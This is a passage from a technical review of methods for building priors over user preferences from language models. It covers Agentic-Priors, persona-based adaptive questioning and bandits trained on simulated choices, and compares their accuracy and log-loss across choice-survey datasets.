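| Dataset | Uninformed | AutoElicit | Agentic-Priors, task only | Agentic-Priors, with facts | Hierarchical Bayes, with facts |
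|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swissmetro | 25.8 / 1.092 | 69.3 / 0.821 | 55.8 / 0.969 | 62.5 / 0.853 | 70.3 / 0.725 |
| London trips | 21.6 / 1.405 | 22.9 / 1.583 | 46.8 / 1.294 | 61.9 / 1.128 | 78.3 / 0.625 |
| Cars, US | 33.6 / 1.101 | 48.9 / 1.220 | 56.5 / 0.962 | 52.3 / 0.989 | 64.1 / 0.789 |
| Cars, China | 36.3 / 1.100 | 46.0 / 1.313 | 44.6 / 1.077 | 43.6 / 1.150 | 50.1 / 0.987 |
| Electric cars | 48.5 / 0.697 | 41.1 / 1.276 | 55.9 / 0.686 | 53.5 / 0.689 | 66.0 / 0.623 |
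| Beer | 35.1 / 1.098 | 27.3 / 1.314 | 40.6 / 1.085 | 48.2 / 1.048 | 54.0 / 0.932 |
| Credit cards | 51.0 / 0.693 | 66.1 / 0.758 | 65.9 / 0.666 | 62.7 / 0.672 | 74.5 / 0.548 |

With facts, Agentic-Priors was more accurate than the uninformed prior on every dataset, by 5 to 40 percentage points. The two largest gains, 37 points on Swissmetro and 40 on London trips, are partly due to a weak baseline, since the uninformed prior did worse than guessing on both. Compared with guessing, the gains are about 28 and 37 points.

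The log-loss results are less impressive. On electric cars, Agentic-Priors scored 0.689, barely better than the 0.693 from assigning equal probability to both options. For Chinese car buyers, it scored 1.150, worse than the uninformed prior's 1.100, though with 100 users a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

AutoElicit was significantly more accurate on Swissmetro, the dataset Arcanjo and colleagues also used to choose $\sigma$. It was significantly less accurate on London trips, electric cars and beer, and the other three comparisons were inconclusive. Its log-loss was worse than the uninformed prior's on six of the seven datasets, as one would expect if its stated widths were too narrow. Its code gives intercepts (such as a basic liking for driving over walking) a fixed prior instead of eliciting one from the model, which may partly explain the weaker results.

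Arcanjo and colleagues also tested a method without a prior or a choice model, called *in-context learning*. The same language model received the facts about the user and any earlier choices, then directly output probabilities for the new options. This method was less accurate than Agentic-Priors on six datasets, significantly so on London trips and credit cards, and was not significantly more accurate on any dataset.

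### What facts about the user add

Facts about the user raised accuracy by 7 points on Swissmetro, 15 on London trips and 8 on beer. On the other four datasets, accuracy was lower with the facts, and the 3-point drop on credit cards was statistically significant. Most of the language model's contribution on those four datasets came from the task description.

The hierarchical prior shows that the language model is only partly responsible for this. Facts raised the prior's accuracy by 7 points on London trips, 8 on beer and 2 on Swissmetro, but changed it by less than half a point on the other four datasets. The London facts include whether someone has a driving licence, a car in the household or a pass for free public transport, which largely determine how that person can travel. The credit-card data record only age, gender and income, which barely improved the hierarchical prior's accuracy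 even though it had learned from hundreds of other customers. The language model seems to have adjusted its answers to these facts anyway.

A language model can also respond too weakly to a fact that matters. Yan, Liu and Yin (2025), in *Valuing Time in Silicon*, had GPT-4o rank driving routes as travellers with different incomes and reasons for travelling. Its rankings implied an average value of time of $7.92 an hour, within the range of $6.02 to $10.56 from a study of real drivers. But raising the traveller's wage from $15 to $50 an hour raised the value of time only from $6.74 to $8.77. The *income elasticity*, roughly the percentage rise in the value of time for a 1% rise in income, stayed below 0.3 in every version of the experiment, lower than in people. As a share of the hourly wage, the value of time was 0.24 at $35 and 0.18 at $50, both within the real drivers' range of 0.14 to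 0.26. At $15, it was 0.45. A prior built this way would therefore be about right for better-paid travellers and too high for low-paid ones.

### What the prior is worth in surveyed users

Arcanjo and colleagues compared the method with the obvious alternative, surveying a few people, to judge whether it is worth using. They fitted hierarchical priors, with facts, to random groups of 2 to 400 respondents and scored each prior on the same test users before observing any of those users' choices. The *exchange rate* is the survey size at which the hierarchical prior starts to outperform the language model's prior. The table gives 95% intervals in brackets.

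| Dataset | Worth in log-loss | Worth in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Swissmetro | 9.6 (5.8 to 23) | 5.9 (5.0 to 19) |
| London trips | 18 (13 to 21) | under 6 |
| Cars, US | 7.1 (5.5 to 8.4) | under 2 |
| Cars, China | 5.7 (3.9 to 8.2) | 3.3 (under 2 to 10) |
| Electric cars | 18 (13 to 33) | under 3 |
| Beer | 38 (23 to 65) | 65 (19 to 432) |
| Credit cards | 12 (9.4 to 14) | 4.0 (under 2 to 6.7) |

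The prior's worth is measured in people who each complete a whole survey, not in single answers. Each Swissmetro respondent made nine choices, so the prior there was worth nearly 90 choices by other people. We can infer little from this about how many choices by the new user would outweigh the prior.

The prior is worth more in log-loss than in accuracy on nearly every dataset because hierarchical priors fitted to a handful of people are often badly overconfident, which log-loss penalises but accuracy does not. This also explains how the prior for Chinese car buyers can be worth six people in log-loss while scoring worse than an uninformed prior. The hierarchical priors used the software's default settings, and more cautious settings for tiny surveys might lower the exchange rates.

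Expressing a prior's value as an equivalent number of surveyed users can also hide real improvements. On London trips, facts about the user lowered log-loss from 1.294 to 1.128, yet Arcanjo and colleagues report that the prior was equivalent to about as many surveyed users without those facts. This is probably because the hierarchical prior improves so steeply over the first few respondents that even a large difference in log-loss corresponds to only a few people. Removing the facts clearly reduced the equivalent number only on Swissmetro, to about 6 users, and on beer, to about 22.

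Other researchers have found values of a similar size in different settings. Zou and Liu compared a model's guesses with regression slopes estimated one feature at a time from 20 observations, and prediction errors were 7% to 13% larger with the estimated slopes. Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, asked 16 models to predict the share of people choosing each answer to 961 survey questions. They define a model's worth as

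$$r = \frac{V}{G}$$

where $V$ is the average variance of a single respondent's answer and $G$ is the model's mean squared error. A random sample of $r$ people would have the same average error. The models were worth between 6 and 23 respondents. This concerns population shares, whereas Agentic-Priors predicts one person's choices, but in both cases the model replaces a small survey at most.

### The sixteenfold widening

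Arcanjo and colleagues first tried to get the width of the prior from the model. On Swissmetro, they asked it for a plausible range for each quantity and converted that range into a standard deviation. They also asked each question eight times, with varied wording, and used the spread of the answers. The table shows log-loss after different numbers of observed choices.

| Source of the prior's width | No choices | 1 choice | 3 choices | 6 choices |
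|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated ranges | 0.883 | 0.877 | 0.862 | 0.842 |
| Stated ranges × 4 | 0.908 | 0.848 | 0.769 | 0.703 |
| Stated ranges × 16 | 0.975 | 0.841 | 0.699 | 0.618 |
| Spread of eight answers | 0.821 | 0.809 | 0.786 | 0.765 |
| Fixed at $\sigma = 1$ | 0.853 | 0.783 | 0.689 | 0.624 |

The narrow priors did well at the cold start, where the spread of eight answers gave the best log-loss, but they slowed learning from the choices that followed. Six choices improved log-loss by 0.04 with the stated ranges and by 0.23 with the fixed width. The stated ranges had to be 16 times as wide before the learner improved as quickly as with the fixed width. Because precision is the inverse of variance, the original ranges gave the prior 256 times the weight of the widened ones.

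No multiple of the stated ranges gave significantly better log-loss than the fixed width at any stage. If the model had been good at judging which of its answers were less certain, some multiple should have done better, because a fixed width ignores such differences. The figure of 16 comes from testing only powers of two on one model and one dataset, so it shouldn't be used as a general correction. A multiple of 8 did nearly as well after six choices, with a log-loss of 0.634.

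### As choices arrive

Agentic-Priors quickly lost much of its early advantage in accuracy. On London trips, electric cars and beer, an uninformed prior caught up after one choice, though its log-loss was still worse. On Swissmetro, US cars and credit cards, Agentic-Priors was still 2 to 4 points more accurate at the last stage that every user reached. In-context learning fell further behind on four datasets, by up to 17 points. This supports updating with Bayes' rule even when the language model could read the choices itself.

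The hierarchical prior remained more accurate. To find out why, Arcanjo and colleagues combined the language model's mean with the covariance from the full survey, and the survey's mean with their own fixed width. Before the user had made any choices, the covariance hardly mattered. On credit cards, the language model's mean gave 62.7% accuracy with the fixed width and 63.7% with the survey's covariance, while the full hierarchical prior, which did not use facts about the user in this test, gave 74.1%. Most of the gap at the cold start therefore came from the model's stated trade-offs. This changed after several choices, as the following accuracies show.

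| Dataset and choices seen | Model's mean, fixed width | Model's mean, survey covariance | Survey mean, fixed width | Survey mean and covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swissmetro, 6 | 72.4 | 73.8 | 76.5 | 77.0 |
| Cars, US, 12 | 67.8 | 70.3 | 71.7 | 72.8 |
| Beer, 5 | 73.6 | 78.4 | 75.0 | 78.3 |
| Credit cards, 11 | 70.9 | 77.5 | 75.4 | 77.9 |

On beer and credit cards, a guessed mean with a good covariance ended up about as accurate as the full hierarchical prior. The covariance helps by linking tastes. If customers who dislike annual fees also tend to dislike high interest rates, the learner can use one choice about fees to learn about both. With equal, independent widths, it has to learn each taste separately. On Swissmetro and US cars, the poor mean still mattered at the end. A better covariance doesn't always improve the predicted probabilities. On London trips, it raised accuracy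 after three choices from 81.1% to 83.3% but worsened log-loss from 0.637 to 0.721.

However, the covariance comes from a survey, and anyone who has a survey can also use its mean. When Arcanjo and colleagues took the covariance from small surveys, replacing the survey's mean with the language model's mean clearly improved log-loss only for electric cars with 10 respondents and beer with up to 15. With 25 or more respondents, the survey's mean gave equal or better log-loss on every dataset. A covariance from an older survey about a similar product might be more useful, but they did not test one.

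### Surveys, straight lines and a small model

Six of the seven datasets record what people said they would choose, when their answers had no consequences for them. Someone who picks the eco-labelled beer in a survey may buy the cheaper one in the shop. None of the data come from people using an assistant, who may answer more carelessly or drop out.

The surveys are also public, so a language model may have been trained on text about them. EPFL's teaching notes, for example, print the Swissmetro coefficients. Bang and colleagues found signs that familiarity inflates results in their own tests. Claude Fable 5.2 was worth 345 respondents on 21 questions from the General Social Survey, a much-cited American survey, but only 13 to 79 on the other six survey programmes. A language-model prior would be most useful for a new product, but there would be no published survey of that product in the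 model's training data.

The choice model assumes that utility is linear in each attribute, and on Swissmetro it gives time and cost one coefficient each. When EPFL let the cost coefficient differ by mode, the fit improved far more than chance would explain. The implied value of an hour was 23 francs based on train fares, 61 based on Swissmetro fares and 70 based on the cost of driving. A question about what someone would pay to save an hour therefore has at least three reasonable answers, and an error in the prior may come from the question as much as from the language model.

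The main language model was also small by current standards, and Arcanjo and colleagues ran it with reasoning turned off. They repeated the cold-start test with seven other open models of 8 to 31 billion parameters, on up to three datasets. Accuracy usually changed by no more than 4 points. One older model, Gemma 3 12B, gave implausibly large amounts of money, and its log-loss on Swissmetro was nearly 1.1 worse than the main model's.

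Small models may do better when asked for amounts of money than when asked to choose between options. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (Reusens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) estimated models' willingness to pay from their choices between hotel rooms. Several small models, including Llama 3.1 8B, tended to pick the first room or chose as if higher prices were better. When Arcanjo and colleagues asked the same Llama model for amounts, its accuracy was within 4 points of the main model's on all three datasets. Their formula helps because it makes the centre of the cost coefficient negative whatever the model answers.

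Nobody has yet reported results for Agentic-Priors with a leading model. In Bang and colleagues' tests, open models of 7 to 27 billion parameters were as informative as 6 to 8 respondents, while GPT-6 Astra was as informative as 21 and Claude Fable 5.2 as 23. If stronger models improve stated trade-offs as much as they improve predictions of survey answers, the estimates of how many surveyed users the priors are equivalent to are too low for the best current models, perhaps by a factor of about three.

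## Simulated people as a set of candidate users

Agentic-Priors starts from one guess about the user and gives every coefficient the same prior width, so the learner has to discover each taste separately. *Adaptive Querying with AI Persona Priors* (Wang, Wu and Zeevi, 2026) instead uses a language model to predict how each of 2,058 personas would answer every question in a survey. It treats a new user as one of these personas, without knowing which, so it needs no coefficients. Each answer the user gives shifts weight towards the personas most likely to have given it. Differences between the personas determine the prior's width and correlations, so an answer about one taste can change the forecast about another.

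Treating a new user as a copy of someone already known is an older idea than language models. *Collaborative Filtering by Personality Diagnosis* (Pennock, Horvitz and colleagues, 2013; first published in 2000) predicted film ratings by assuming that each new user's ratings matched those of one of 5,000 earlier users, plus random noise. Given two of a new user's ratings on a scale from 0 to 5, its predictions of the others were off by 1.04 points on average, compared with 1.11 to 1.30 for four other methods. The method works only if many people have already rated the same films. Wang and colleagues use a language model's guesses in place of those ratings.

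### Updating the weights

Let $p(\theta)$ be the starting weight of persona $\theta$, and $\mu_{\theta,x,k}$ the probability that this persona gives answer $k$ to question $x$. Once the user has given answers $y_i$ to a set of questions $I$, Bayes' rule makes the new weights

$$p(\theta \mid y_I) = \frac{p(\theta)\prod_{i\in I}\mu_{\theta,i,y_i}}{\sum_{\theta'} p(\theta')\prod_{i\in I}\mu_{\theta',i,y_i}}$$

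and the forecast for a question the user hasn't answered is the weighted average of the personas' probabilities:

$$P(Y_x = k \mid y_I) = \sum_{\theta}\mu_{\theta,x,k}\;p(\theta \mid y_I)$$

Both formulas are exact and quick to compute because the list of personas is finite. They assume that a person's answers are independent of one another once we know which persona the person is.

The profiles describe real Americans who had each answered more than 500 questions about their background, personality and economic behaviour. For each profile and question, GPT-5-mini assigned probabilities to four possible answers. Wang and colleagues prompted it to allow for realistic human uncertainty and to avoid probabilities of 0 and 1 in nearly all cases. They collected these probabilities in advance for about 187,000 profile-question pairs, so the interview doesn't require a language model.

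Suppose an assistant has three personas for a new traveller: a busy consultant, a student short of money, and a nervous driver. It offers a choice between a four-hour bus for 20 francs and a two-hour hired car for 60, and the traveller takes the bus. It then offers the earlier choice between the train and the slower, cheaper car, and the traveller takes the train.

| Persona | Starting weight | Chance of bus | Weight after bus | Chance of train | Weight after both |
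|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultant | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.116 | 0.8 | 0.187 |
| Student | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.558 | 0.2 | 0.224 |
| Nervous driver | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.326 | 0.9 | 0.589 |

After the bus choice, the student had the highest weight. After the train choice, the nervous driver did, despite starting with the lowest. Suppose the assistant then has to predict whether this traveller would pay 20 francs extra for an express train, and the three personas would do so with probabilities of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.4. The predicted probability that the traveller would pay starts at 0.59, falls to 0.35 after the bus choice and rises to 0.45 after the train choice.

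### Choosing the next question

An interviewer with time for only a few questions should ask the ones that say most about what it has to predict. Wang and colleagues measure uncertainty by *entropy*, $H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$, which is zero when one answer is certain and highest when all are equally likely. For each question $x$ that the learner could ask, they compute the uncertainty it should expect to be left with about a set of target questions $I^*$:

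$$\Delta(x) = \sum_k P(Y_x = k \mid y_I)\sum_{x'\in I^*} H(Y_{x'} \mid y_I,\, Y_x = k)$$

The learner asks the question with the lowest $\Delta$, updates the weights and repeats the calculation. This rule is called *greedy* because it looks only one question ahead.

In the travel example, the entropy of the express-train forecast starts at 0.677. Asking about the train and the car would reduce it to 0.637 on average, and asking about the bus would reduce it to 0.582, so the bus question should come first. It reduces entropy more because it separates the consultant, who would probably pay for the express, from the other two personas, while the train question groups the consultant with the nervous driver.

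A simpler alternative is to choose a fixed set of questions before the interview and ask everyone the same ones. This method uses the same measure of uncertainty but averages over all the answers that users might give. Pennock and colleagues suggested a more adaptive interview, which quantifies the burden of another question on the user's patience and stops when that burden would outweigh the expected gain in accuracy.

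### Fitting the weights to real people

The personas could all start with equal weight, but some may resemble hardly anyone in the population. If answers from earlier respondents are available, Wang and colleagues choose the weights that make those answers most probable, by maximising

$$\sum_{j=1}^{N}\ln\sum_\theta p(\theta)\,p(Y^{(j)}\mid\theta)$$

where $Y^{(j)}$ contains all the answers of respondent $j$. The computer alternates between two steps. It works out how much weight each respondent's answers would give to each persona, then sets each persona's starting weight to its average over all respondents. A respondent who chose the bus and the train in the example would contribute 0.187, 0.224 and 0.589 to those averages. Repeating the steps moves weight away from personas that match few people. With 70,767 respondents, this took four minutes on a laptop.

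Each persona's fitted weight applies across all questions, so adding a question requires new prompts but no new respondents. However, every result on real people in the experiment used fitted weights, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method would work for a population that nobody has surveyed.

### Predicting answers to a values survey

The experiment used WorldValuesBench, a dataset of more than 94,000 people's answers to an international survey about subjects such as family, politics and religion. Wang and colleagues kept 91 questions with four ordered answer options, fitted the weights on 80% of the people and tested on the other 17,692. They picked five questions at random as targets and let each method use each person's answers to up to 86 others.

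The main competitor was *computerised adaptive testing*, which exam designers use to choose each candidate's next question. It places a person at a position $t$ on a hidden trait, such as ability or religiosity. In one standard version, the probability of giving answer $k$ or higher to question $x$ is

$$P(Y_x \ge k \mid t) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-a_x(t-b_{x,k}))}$$

where $a_x$ says how sharply the question separates people and $b_{x,k}$ says where each answer begins. Estimating these numbers takes many people's answers to every question. Wang and colleagues used the same 70,767 people for this as for the persona weights, which is generous to the adaptive test. The table gives log-loss by number of questions asked. Guessing evenly among four answers would score 1.386.

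| Method | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 30 | 50 | 86 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personas, greedy questions | 1.019 | 1.006 | 1.001 | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| Personas, fixed set | 1.039 | 1.020 | 0.991 | 0.977 | 0.981 | 0.988 | 0.998 |
| Personas, random questions | 1.033 | 1.022 | 1.015 | 1.010 | 1.005 | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| Adaptive test, one trait | 1.074 | 1.067 | 1.058 | 1.046 | 1.031 | 1.019 | 1.005 |
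| Adaptive test, three traits | 1.044 | 1.033 | 1.022 | 1.015 | 1.011 | 1.011 | 1.006 |

Five questions chosen greedily did about as well as 12 chosen at random, or as 17 from the three-trait test. This is a good result for American personas on a survey that covers dozens of countries. But the differences are small in absolute terms, since improving the log-loss from 1.019 to 0.977 raises the typical probability given to a person's actual answer only from 36% to 38%.

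The fixed set was no better than random questions at first, but by 15 questions it was ahead of the greedy method, and it stayed ahead until few questions were left. Its predictions were best after 20 questions, and the next 66 answers made them worse. The standard errors are only 0.002 to 0.003, so chance differences between test users can't explain this. But they don't account for the choice of targets. If the five target questions were different, the fixed set might move ahead earlier, later or not at all.

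### Why more answers can make predictions worse

Wang and colleagues also tested the method on simulated users, each drawn from one of the personas. For these users, extra answers helped throughout, and the greedy method was best at every stage until all the questions had been asked, improving from 1.089 after five questions to 1.006 after 86. The method's trouble with real people therefore seems to come from *misspecification*, meaning that none of the personas fits them exactly.

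Bayes' rule assumes that one persona on the list is right, so it keeps moving weight towards whichever fits best, even if none is right. Suppose two personas are both wrong about a user, but one gives the user's answers 5% more probability on average. After 20 answers, the odds in its favour have grown by a factor of 2.7, and both personas still affect the forecast. After 86 answers, the odds have grown by a factor of 66, and the forecast depends almost entirely on one wrong persona. That persona may also have fitted best on questions that have little to do with the targets.

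Assuming that answers are independent makes the problem worse. If a user is more religious than any persona that otherwise resembles them, their answers to ten questions about religion will count as ten separate pieces of evidence for a devout persona, when they are closer to one piece of evidence repeated. Predictions of the user's views on work and politics will then also shift toward the devout persona's views.

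Greedy questioning has another problem because it uses the personas both to interpret answers and to choose questions. A wealthy traveller might take the bus because it stops outside their front door. That answer increases the student persona's weight, so the learner looks for questions that are informative about people like the student and may never ask the one that would reveal the mistake. The method also favours questions that it expects to make the forecast more confident, based on the personas' own probabilities. If those probabilities are wrong, the forecast can become more confident without becoming more accurate. With only five questions, the weights are still spread over many personas, so this problem matters less than the benefit of asking relevant questions. Wang and colleagues explain why the greedy method falls behind in much the same way, though they measured only the predictions,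 not how concentrated the weights became.

Earlier work on adaptive experiments supports this account. *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias* (Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2022) illustrates it with data from the curve $y = x^2$. A learner that knows the answer is some multiple of $x^2$ can observe only one end of the curve without harm, but one that wrongly assumes a straight line will fit that end and be badly wrong at the other. In the paper's simulations, including one of preference learning, adaptive questioning led to more bias when the assumed model was further from the truth, and less when the model assumed noisier answers.

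Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, split the prediction error into parts. Let $f^\star$ be the truth, $\bar f$ the best approximation the model can make, and $\hat f$ what the learner ends up with. Averaged over the cases it has to predict, the squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}[(\hat f - f^\star)^2] = \mathbb{E}[(\bar f - f^\star)^2] + \mathbb{E}[(\hat f - \bar f)^2] + 2\,\mathbb{E}[(\bar f - f^\star)(\hat f - \bar f)]$$

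The first term on the right is the model's built-in error, which no choice of questions can reduce. The middle term is the error from learning with limited data, and it can be large if the questions are unlike the cases to be predicted. The last term is positive when the learning error is in the same direction as the built-in error and negative when the two partly cancel. If the model is correct, only the middle term remains. Standard adaptive questioning does not account for how representative the questions are or whether the errors cancel, so it works as intended only when the model is nearly right. Tang and colleagues propose a selection rule that considers both, which is one of several remedies for misfit.

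### Changing the personas' confidence

The personas' stated probabilities determine how fast the weights move, so Wang and colleagues tested more and less confident versions of them. In one variant, the language model named only each persona's most likely answer, which then received a probability of 0.9 or 0.7, with the rest shared among the other three answers. In another, they applied the temperature formula to the stated probabilities, squaring them to sharpen the distribution and taking square roots to soften it. For example, if a persona's probabilities are 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, sharpening raises the highest to 0.86 and softening lowers it to 0.42. The table gives log-loss for 10,000 of the test users.

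| Persona probabilities | Greedy, 5 questions | Greedy, 20 | Fixed set, 5 | Fixed set, 20 | All 86 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As the model stated them | 1.003 | 0.984 | 1.022 | 0.962 | 0.979 |
| Single answer at 0.9 | 1.218 | 1.399 | 1.029 | 1.291 | 1.472 |
| Single answer at 0.7 | 1.065 | 1.121 | 1.080 | 1.106 | 1.168 |
| Sharpened | 1.052 | 1.094 | 1.005 | 1.021 | 1.085 |
| Softened | 1.098 | 1.078 | 1.097 | 1.074 | 1.069 |

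Near-certain answers hurt the predictions most. When a persona's most likely answer has a probability of 0.9, each of the other three has about 0.033. A single reply then multiplies the odds of a persona that predicted it, relative to one that didn't, by 27, and two such replies multiply them by 729. One persona gets almost all the weight before the learner has much evidence, and it would take several surprising answers to undo this. After 20 greedily chosen questions, the predictions were worse than giving all four answers equal probability.

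Sharpening had a similar but milder effect. With the fixed set, it slightly improved predictions after five and ten questions, when faster learning still helped, but made them clearly worse after 15 or more.

Softening made predictions worse at every stage, but it largely removed the symptoms of bias, which fits Sloman and colleagues' finding that assuming more noise reduces bias. Log-loss with softened probabilities never rose by more than 0.001 as answers came in, and after 20 questions the gap between the greedy method and the fixed set was only 0.004, down from 0.022. Predictions got worse because the same softened probabilities went into both the updates and the predictions, which made every forecast vaguer. Softening only the updates might have worked better.

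Wang and colleagues conclude that the model's stated probabilities are already well calibrated for this purpose. This goes a little beyond the evidence, since they tried only one sharper and one softer setting, and a milder adjustment might help. But asking the model for a whole distribution worked far better than asking for one answer and adding noise.

The number of personas had surprisingly little effect on log-loss. Merging similar personas into 200 groups left it almost unchanged, and merging them into 50 raised it by at most 0.015. Adding more personas of the same kind would therefore be unlikely to fix the misfit. How faithfully each profile represents a real individual is a separate problem.

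### Learning how preferences go together

PEP (Preference Elicitation with Priors) gets its correlations from earlier users instead of from a language model. Bose and colleagues presented it at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2026, and later renamed it CAPE. The system finds out how someone wants an AI assistant to explain things, for example how formally or in how much detail. It has 15 such criteria for each task. Most users care about only two to four of them, and PEP can ask about five.

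PEP has a version based on types of user, but a plain linear regression did better on every dataset. It predicts the user's rating $v_c$ of criterion $c$ as

$$v_c = \beta_c^{\top} z + \epsilon$$

where $z$ records which of the other criteria the user has rated so far, and how. The system learns the weights $\beta_c$ in advance from people whose ratings on the criteria are known. If people who reject a conversational tone usually want formal definitions, one answer about tone changes both the forecast for definitions and the choice of the next question. The whole system has about 12,000 parameters.

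Bose and colleagues compared it with an 8-billion-parameter language model they had trained by reinforcement learning to ask useful questions. Another language model judged how well the final explanations suited each user. In the table, a generic explanation scores 0 and an explanation written with full knowledge of the user's preferences scores 100.

| | Medicine | Mathematics | Social reasoning | Common sense | Average |
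|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEP, five questions | 77.4 | 80.1 | 87.3 | 78.2 | 80.8 |
| Average preferences, no questions | 73.2 | 74.3 | 82.1 | 72.4 | 75.5 |
| Reinforcement learning | 71.4 | 76.2 | 71.3 | 55.2 | 68.5 |

The trained model received only one score at the end of each conversation, which gave it little information about which questions had been useful. In mathematics, it ended up asking every user the same questions. When two users gave different answers, PEP asked them different next questions 39% to 62% of the time. To match PEP's results, the trained model needed 2.5 times as many questions in mathematics and seven times as many in medicine. In the other two subjects, the trained model did worse with 15 questions than PEP did with one.

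The row for average preferences is the more informative comparison. Assuming that each user wants what the average user wants, without asking any questions, scored 75.5, well above reinforcement learning. PEP's five questions raised the score by about five points. That gain depended much more on the learned correlations between preferences than on how the questions were chosen. When Bose and colleagues removed the correlations, asking questions barely improved on the average-preferences score. When they kept the correlations but chose questions at random, the system needed only one extra question to match the full version of PEP.

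But those correlations may not hold for real people. The users came from the benchmark in *PrefDisco* (Li, Bose and colleagues, 2025), for which GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the personas and their preferences. PEP therefore learned the patterns that language models put into invented people, who also answer more consistently than real ones. PEP is designed to learn from real users, but its results come from simulated ones, whereas the persona prior was tested on thousands of real respondents.

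The methods differ in what they need from people before the first new user arrives.

| Method | Needed from real people | Needed to add a question |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive test | Many people's answers to every question | Many new answers |
| Personality diagnosis | Ratings of the same items by many users | New ratings |
| PEP | Ratings by many users on the full list of criteria | New ratings |
| Persona prior | Detailed profiles and, to fit the weights, answers from earlier respondents | New prompts only |

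The persona prior's profiles required more than 500 answers per person, but an analyst can reuse them for any subject on which the language model can make a sensible guess. PEP needs less data from each person and learns directly from those data how preferences go together, but a company launching a new kind of product would have to collect new data.

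## Simulated choices used as training data

A language model can also supply a prior less directly, by answering choice questions as thousands of invented users. The designer trains a learner on those answers as if people had given them, then updates it with feedback from real users. The prior is implicit in the trained learner, and its width depends mainly on how many answers the designer generated.

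### Learning from invented users

Most researchers who have tried this use a *contextual bandit*, a learner that makes repeated recommendations and improves from the responses. At each step, the learner receives some facts about a user (the context), picks one of the available options, and observes the user's response to that option alone. It therefore has to try options it has little data on as well as those that look best. Its *regret* is the reward it has missed by not always picking the best option. If a good recommendation is worth 1 and a bad one 0, an assistant that recommends the wrong journey to 40 travellers out of 100 has a regret of 40. A new bandit's first choices are close to random, so its regret grows fastest at the cold start.

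In *Jump Starting Bandits with LLM-Generated Prior Knowledge*, Alamdari, Cao and Wilson (2024) proposed training the bandit on simulated choices before using it with real people. They invented users by picking traits at random from a list, described each user in words, and prompted a language model to predict which of two options that user would prefer. When they instead asked for a score from 0 to 100, all the options received nearly the same score.

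In the first experiment, the bandit chose among four styles of charity email for 1,000 invented donors. Training on answers from three language models cut regret over the first 1,000 steps by 14% to 17%. But another language model, GPT-4o, had supplied the donors' "true" preferences, so this result mostly shows that language models give similar answers.

The second experiment used a July 2020 survey in which 1,970 Americans chose five times between two hypothetical COVID-19 vaccines that differed in efficacy, side effects, country of origin and other attributes. A bandit first trained on 10,000 users simulated by a language model had 19% to 20% less regret over the first 1,000 real answers than an untrained one, with each of four language models. With GPT-3.5, the advantage shrank to 15% after 2,000 answers and 8% after all 9,855. Leaving out age, gender and other personal details reduced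 the early advantage only from 19% to 15%, but each user's description still included information related to COVID-19 and vaccines.

This bandit fits one set of coefficients for everybody rather than a separate model for each person. Each coefficient measures how a user's trait changes the importance of a vaccine's attribute, such as how much more efficacy matters to older people. A respondent's five answers change the forecasts for everyone with similar traits by the same small amount.

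### How the number of answers becomes the prior's strength

The bandits in these experiments learn by *ridge regression*, a linear regression that pulls coefficients slightly towards zero. In the notation of Bayley, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Jump Start or False Start?*, training on synthetic answers gives

$$A_0 = X^{\top}X + \tau I, \qquad \theta_0 = A_0^{-1}X^{\top}y$$

where $X$ has one row of features for each synthetic answer, $y$ lists the answers, and $\tau$ sets the pull towards zero. The learner meets its first real user with $\theta_0$ as the centre of its prior and $A_0$ as the precision. Each real answer with features $x$ then adds $xx^{\top}$ to $A_0$, which is exactly what each synthetic answer added. The prior's effective sample size is therefore about the number of synthetic answers, even if the designer chose that number only because it fitted the budget.

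If all answers are equally informative and $\tau$ is negligible, $n$ real answers have a weight of $n/(N+n)$ against $N$ synthetic ones. Against 10,000 synthetic answers, 1,000 real ones have a weight of 9%, and 20 from one traveller would have 0.2%.

This would be too strong for a single traveller even if the simulation were perfect, because the regression accounts for differences between people only through their recorded traits. In Revelt and Train's simulated data, a correct population prior was about as informative as five choices.

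Real simulations are far from perfect, and generating more answers doesn't make them better. Bang and colleagues, who found the best model worth about 23 respondents on older surveys, also worked out how to combine such a model with real respondents. If $\bar x$ is the average answer of $n$ people and $c$ is the model's prediction, they count the prediction as $w$ extra respondents:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{n\bar x + wc}{n+w}$$

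The best $w$ equals the model's worth, and any weight up to twice that is better than ignoring the model. With 100 real respondents and a weight of 23, the combined estimate is as accurate as one from 123 people. With a weight of 10,000, the same formula gives the accuracy of an estimate from about 23 people, so most of the benefit of the 100 real answers is lost. These calculations are for population shares, but the bandit's coefficients are also population averages. The right number of simulated answers depends on how far they differ from people's, and *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (2025) points out that this gap is unknown in practice.

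In *Generative Augmented Inference of LLM-generated Data for Market Research*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that a language model predicted people's choices on the vaccine survey with 54% accuracy, barely better than chance. They warn that pooling a model's answers with human ones as if they were equivalent can add bias that outweighs the benefit of the extra data and make the confidence intervals invalid. *Large Language Models for Market Research* (2024) reports substantial mismatches for a range of models on the same survey. It adds that pooling would have worked much better if the models had memorised the survey's data.

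Predictions this poor could still cut a bandit's regret by a fifth, probably because random errors, unlike systematic ones, cancel out over thousands of answers. Even a slight tendency to prefer the right vaccine would then be enough to give most of the important coefficients the right sign.

### When a warm start beats a cold one

Bandit researchers call a learner with earlier training a *warm start*. Bayley and colleagues analysed when it helps by defining a *prior error*,

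$$\mathcal{B}_0 = \sqrt{(\theta_0-\theta^\star)^{\top}A_0\,(\theta_0-\theta^\star)}$$

where $\theta^\star$ contains the true coefficients. With a single coefficient, this is the distance between the prior's centre and the truth, multiplied by the square root of the prior's precision. It is roughly the number of the prior's own standard deviations by which the centre is off. A centre that is off by 0.1 gives a prior error of 3.2 if the precision is 1,000 and 10 if it is 10,000.

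After $t$ real answers, with high probability, the learner's estimate $\hat\theta_t$ satisfies

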